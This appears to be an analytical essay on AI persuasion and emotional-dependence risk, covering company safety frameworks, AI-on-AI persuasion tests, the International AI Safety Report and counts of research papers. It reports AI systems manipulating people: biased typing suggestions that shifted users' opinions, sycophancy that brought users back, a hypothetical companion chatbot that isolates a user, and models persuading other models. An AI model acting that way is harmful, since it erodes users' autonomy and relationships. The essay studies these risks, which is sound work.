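In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed the risk, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The definition focuses on misuse and very large-scale harm, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that made some of its users dependent on it without anyone intending it.

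Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases its strictest safeguards on abilities other than persuasion, such as help with biological weapons and automated AI research. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". That was a fair description of the research at the time, but the uncertainty was also a reason to fund experiments. Anthropic's separate usage policy forbids customers from using its models for fraud and political influence campaigns.

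In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. OpenAI thus agreed to assess manipulation three months after deciding to leave persuasion out of its own framework.

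All these companies could read the same experiments in 2025. They differed over what counts as a severe harm, who should deal with it and how much evidence a rule needs. None of them justified its choice by denying that machines can persuade people.

### Testing persuasion on other models

For a company that wants to measure persuasion before every release, experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory have tried using AI models as the audience. In their first report, they also tested persuasion on human participants, in conversations on nine controversial topics. More capable models generally changed people's opinions more, while weaker ones more often backfired and strengthened the original view.

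*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which ten recent models tried to persuade another model. In one test, the persuader tried to reverse the other model's attitude, and any movement in the intended direction counted as a success. Success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%. In a second test, on manipulating a vote, they ranged from 65.3% to 94.4%.

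The two tests gave different results about which models were dangerous. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at changing attitudes and the highest at manipulating votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first in the attitude test but scored only 77.4% in the vote test. A company using only one of these tests could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which test it chose.

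Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to the audience, which was made up of language models, because developers train such models to comply with what users want. The test may therefore measure the listeners' compliance more than the speaker's skill. The researchers also trained two models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of how people with different personalities behave. Average opinion shifts fell by about half in one model and about 60% in the other. This training is useful for protecting AI systems that negotiate or vote on someone's behalf, but it doesn't protect people whom an AI tries to persuade.

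### The International AI Safety Report

The closest thing to a shared official view is the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts, and can match experts when both write static text. They considered evidence published before December 2025, so they did not include the later experiments in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers.

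Bengio and colleagues were more cautious about events outside the laboratory, where they found that the use of AI for manipulation was "documented but not yet widespread". AI companies that investigated influence campaigns found little sign that the content had spread far, and only about 1% of the posts that social media users or moderators flagged as misleading were classified as AI-generated. They suggested that distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and that people are harder to persuade when they have something to lose by being wrong. However, one study estimated that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation, a small but practical example of persuasion that works on people doing their jobs.

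Bengio and colleagues put companion chatbots in a separate chapter on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and act on them. The evidence there was mixed, and some research found no measurable effect on emotional dependence. OpenAI's data suggested that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million users, that would be about 490,000 people a week. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused any of those crises.

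The same chapter covers influence that doesn't resemble persuasion. In one experiment, 1,506 people wrote about a social issue with an AI system that suggested words as they typed. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' own opinions moved towards it by 13 percentage points. Fewer than 30% noticed the bias. Everyone knew a machine was making the suggestions, so a rule requiring AI systems to identify themselves would have changed nothing. In a medical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI, which suggests that people can come to depend on a system without feeling affection for it.

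Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. California's first bot law shows how acting early can lead to an ineffective rule. Legislators recognized that machines could influence people, but they acted before chatbots worked well and chose a remedy that later experiments did little to support.

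## Other explanations for the late start

Several groups have counted research papers and lists of possible harms, which usually appear before laws and company policies. The counts show roughly when researchers turned to manipulation, emotional dependence and social engineering. They also help test whether something other than a belief about machines held the work back.

### Lists of AI risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects documents that list the risks of AI in general and sorts their entries into 24 types. By March 2026, it covered 74 documents with 1,725 entries.

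| Type of risk | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use, including emotional dependence | 33% |
| Mistreatment of AI systems that might have feelings | 3% |

The average document covered eight of the 24 risk types, so the average risk appeared in a third of the documents. Fraud and overreliance appeared about that often, though much less often than discrimination or weapons.

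Sorting the 72 documents that had usable entries by date gives a rough timeline:

| Date of document | Documents | Mention fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Mention overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 16 | 4 (25%) | 5 (31%) |
| 2023 | 25 | 7 (28%) | 3 (12%) |
| 2024 | 20 | 13 (65%) | 11 (55%) |
| 2025 | 11 | 3 (27%) | 5 (45%) |

Mentions of both risks became much more common in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. The figures for other years are less reliable because there are so few documents. Two of the 16 early documents are successive versions of DeepMind's list of risks from language models, and they contain half of the early mentions of fraud.

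Counting mentions can also be a poor measure of how much attention emotional dependence received. The overreliance type covers people who trust a chatbot in a medical emergency as well as people who become attached to one. Slattery and colleagues counted DeepMind's 2021 list under this type, although the list had no entry for emotional dependence. They also excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so they would leave out a whole report on companion chatbots but count one line in a long list.

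Fraud is more prominent in reports of actual harm than in lists of risks. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of 426 incidents of malicious use (77%) involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The people who write the lists may underrate fraud. But victims are also more likely to report a scam than a propaganda campaign they never noticed, and the fraud category includes fake sexual images as well as deception for money.

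### Research papers

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found in *AI safety* that research on the subject had increased significantly since 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found growth since 2016, with many papers on how to stop programs that learn by trial and error from doing damage.

AI safety research was still a small field in 2020. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all papers), 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Nearly three quarters of the safety papers examined the inner workings of models, attacked models to find their weaknesses, or trained them to behave as intended. Only about 1% involved studies of people. None of the 19 categories of safety research covered persuasion or emotional dependence, so a paper on either would have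 been counted under another category or not as safety research.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched directly for work on dependence in the titles and abstracts of conference papers. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, ten concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found only two papers on addiction in four years of proceedings. But their published search terms include "addictive" and "dopamine" and not "companion", "attachment" or "sycophancy", so they probably missed some relevant work.

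They also searched company reports on seven families of AI models and found little about dependence. Their list of OpenAI's models does not name GPT-4o, whose 2024 safety report warned about emotional reliance.

Counts of conference papers leave out much of the evidence, because many experiments on persuasion and attachment appeared in medical, psychological and general science journals. The counts also do not measure money or effort, since a year-long trial and an afternoon's test of a chatbot each count as one paper.

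Even if a low count of papers is accurate, it is weak evidence that researchers thought a risk impossible. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on four subjects that feature heavily in warnings about advanced AI: deceptive AI systems, ways to control untrustworthy ones, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological weapons. Safety researchers had been warning about several of these for years, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the shortage.

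### Early systems were too weak

If the weakness of early chatbots caused the delay, research should have begun soon after better ones appeared. People who had always thought machines could persuade should have started at about the same time as those who had doubted it. Work on other dangers of conversational AI should have started then too.

All but five of the documents in the risk repository date from after 2020, so most lists of AI risks of any kind are recent. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and by the end of 2021 Kokotajlo, Barnes and two groups at DeepMind had written about how language models might influence people. Early systems gave researchers little to study. Project Debater lost to a champion in 2019, OpenAI found no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused, and in an early experiment people wrote more effective phishing emails than GPT-3 did.

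This explanation works best for persuasion in conversation. It is less convincing for fraud, since Seymour and Tully's crude program was already getting strangers to click on links in 2016. It is weakest for emotional dependence, because Bickmore and Picard's simple exercise adviser had made people feel cared for by 2005. There were also real users to study after Luka launched Replika in 2017, but the four-week trial that measured dependence on ChatGPT came out eight years later.

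The weakness of existing systems had not stopped AI safety researchers from working on superintelligent machines, which did not exist. Much of that work was theoretical, whereas an experiment on persuasion needs a machine that can hold a conversation. But a researcher could have theorized about emotional dependence in 2014 as easily as Bostrom wrote about social manipulation.

### Influence and dependence are hard to measure

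Researchers can measure how well a phishing email works by counting clicks, but it is much harder to find out whether a chatbot has damaged someone's friendships. If this difficulty caused the delay, we would expect researchers to have studied fraud first, persuasion next and dependence last. We would also expect them not to have studied other slow harms, including ones that everybody thought possible.

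The studies came in roughly the right order. Seymour and Tully counted clicks in 2016, the first comparisons of AI and human persuaders began in 2019, and the ChatGPT trial came in 2025. Research on other slow harms also lagged. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no conference papers on deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities people hand over to a machine, although few people doubt that skills fade without practice.

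*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) reviewed the safety tests its authors could find up to October 2023. It found 83 tests of whether systems misrepresented groups of people or produced offensive content, but few tests of any kind that studied people using a system. Coverage was particularly poor for harms to human autonomy, such as when a chatbot wins someone's trust and then nudges them into unsafe behaviour. The review also warns that some harms are hard to trace even in hindsight, and gives the link between social media and teenage eating disorders as an example.

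According to the same review, developers working to tight deadlines reuse old tests, so risks that have no test remain neglected. For example, researchers introduced a test of biased language in 2019, and the developers of GPT-3 adapted it. DeepMind then expanded it for a model called Gopher, and Google drew on that version for PaLM 2.

Most safety tests examine one reply at a time. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails for manipulation and dependence. Some harm comes from repetition. For example, a woman might often tell a chatbot that a friend has invited her out, and each time it says it would love to keep her company if she'd rather stay in. Each reply is kind on its own, but she might lose the friend after thirty of them. Other behaviour, such as talking about a relationship with the user,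 tends to appear only after several exchanges.

A complete transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not what happened to the woman. To find that out, researchers have to follow people over time, which is expensive. Records of real conversations would help, but companies control most of them, users have a right to privacy, and records alone cannot establish what caused a change. It is also hard to justify ethically assigning lonely people to use a companion chatbot for a year if the researcher expects it to harm them.

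Researchers could get around some of these obstacles. Bickmore and Picard had run a month-long trial with 101 people two decades earlier. The ChatGPT trial compared versions of an ordinary product, which avoided part of the ethical problem.

Long trials do not always take more total participant time than short ones, either. If all 981 participants in that trial used ChatGPT for the required five minutes a day, they spent about 2,300 hours on it. The 76,977 people in the 2025 experiments on political persuasion talked to AI for about nine minutes each, or about 11,500 hours in total. The longer trial mainly required patience and a way to keep participants from dropping out.

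Silva and Oduro's figures are also evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the late start. They found that 10.5% of AI ethics papers involved studies of people, compared with 1.1% of safety papers. Such studies were similarly difficult for both groups, so the difference probably has more to do with training and habit. Many safety researchers come from computer science, where people normally get results by running tests overnight on a server.

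Difficulty is an especially poor explanation for persuasion, since it costs little to ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation.

### Companies had little reason to look

A chatbot company may earn more when users find its product hard to leave. If this incentive delayed research, companies would likely have studied harms that drive customers away or break the law, and avoided studying harms that accompany heavy use. Universities, which earn nothing from users' attachment, would likely have studied those neglected harms much more than companies did. Lawsuits and new laws would also likely have changed companies' priorities, even without new evidence about what machines can do.

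Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies did behave like this. A chatbot that makes fewer factual errors and produces less offensive content is easier to sell, while one that encourages people to log off loses traffic. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic AI, which is consistent with this argument.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. None of the 11 categories covered persuasion of users or their dependence on AI. But the review included only research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, so it may have excluded work on persuasion and dependence,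 and it could not count unpublished studies.

The comparison with universities gives this explanation less support. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with a group of risks from AI products in everyday use. If profit were the main obstacle, the gap should have been wider. But the group covers medical advice, invented facts and copyright as well as persuasion, so the figures are weak evidence about persuasion itself.

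Strauss and colleagues answer that companies hold the data that outside researchers would need. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that universities tend to follow industry's choice of subjects. Either could be true, but both make the explanation harder to test, because it now predicts that everyone would neglect the subject, whether or not they stand to profit.

OpenAI's conduct does not fit neatly with the explanation that companies neglected these risks because they profit from engagement. OpenAI listed persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023, and in 2025 it worked with MIT on two studies of emotional dependence on its own product. Profit from engagement also cannot explain why work on fraud was slow, since fraud mostly brings chatbot companies bad publicity, or why work was slow in the decades before anyone sold companion chatbots.

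Executives who avoid studying attachment because they make money from it must think that a machine can win people's attachment. Where profit did discourage research, the people who made that decision are therefore unlikely to have also been influenced by the belief that machines cannot do this. Outsiders who did hold that belief may still have made things easier for such a company by not asking questions.

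### Researchers worked in separate fields

Someone studying superintelligence in 2014 had no professional reason to read about a children's CD-ROM that praised users for eating vegetables. If such divisions between fields caused the delay, one field should have had useful findings that researchers in another lacked, and progress should have followed when somebody brought the two fields together.

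*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

But AI ethics is largely about fairness and accountability, and it was not the field that had studied how people respond to computers. Roytburg and Miller did not include the main conferences on human-computer interaction, so their map does not show how far safety researchers were from the researchers who followed Nass and Picard. Researchers also read work by people they never write with. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both safety and ethics, so ideas may have spread further than the collaborations suggest.

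Citations are more direct evidence. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited none of the best-known researchers on social responses to computers. DeepMind's 2021 list of risks cited later work in that tradition and included conversational systems that exploit users' trust. We would expect this pattern if reading across fields had helped, although the arrival of GPT-3 in the meantime might also explain it.

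Many people who worried about influence focused on social media. Of the risk repository's 16 documents from before 2023, nine covered disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, while only four covered fraud and targeted manipulation. California's 2018 law was about automated accounts, and one of OpenAI's partners studied how people responded to disinformation written by GPT-2. Silva and Oduro had a category of 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse, but no category for persuasion in private conversation.

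Studying posts and feeds was a sensible priority after the 2016 American election, because social media companies already had billions of users and few people talked to chatbots for long. But research on what a large audience sees reveals little about what happens when one person confides in a machine every night.

The main weakness of this explanation is that researchers in human-computer interaction had little evidence of harm to pass on. They had shown that people could grow fond of a computer, but not how often this led to dependence.

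Some people also worked in both fields without starting the missing experiments. Dario Amodei co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the 2018 report on malicious use, but the first controlled test of whether an undisclosed AI could win people's trust over a week did not appear until 2025.

The separation may have come partly from the belief. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought that systems which only make recommendations can usually do little harm. Anyone who thought this had little reason to read research on how people respond to talking machines. But they may instead have thought it because they had never come across that research, and the missing citations are equally consistent with both explanations.
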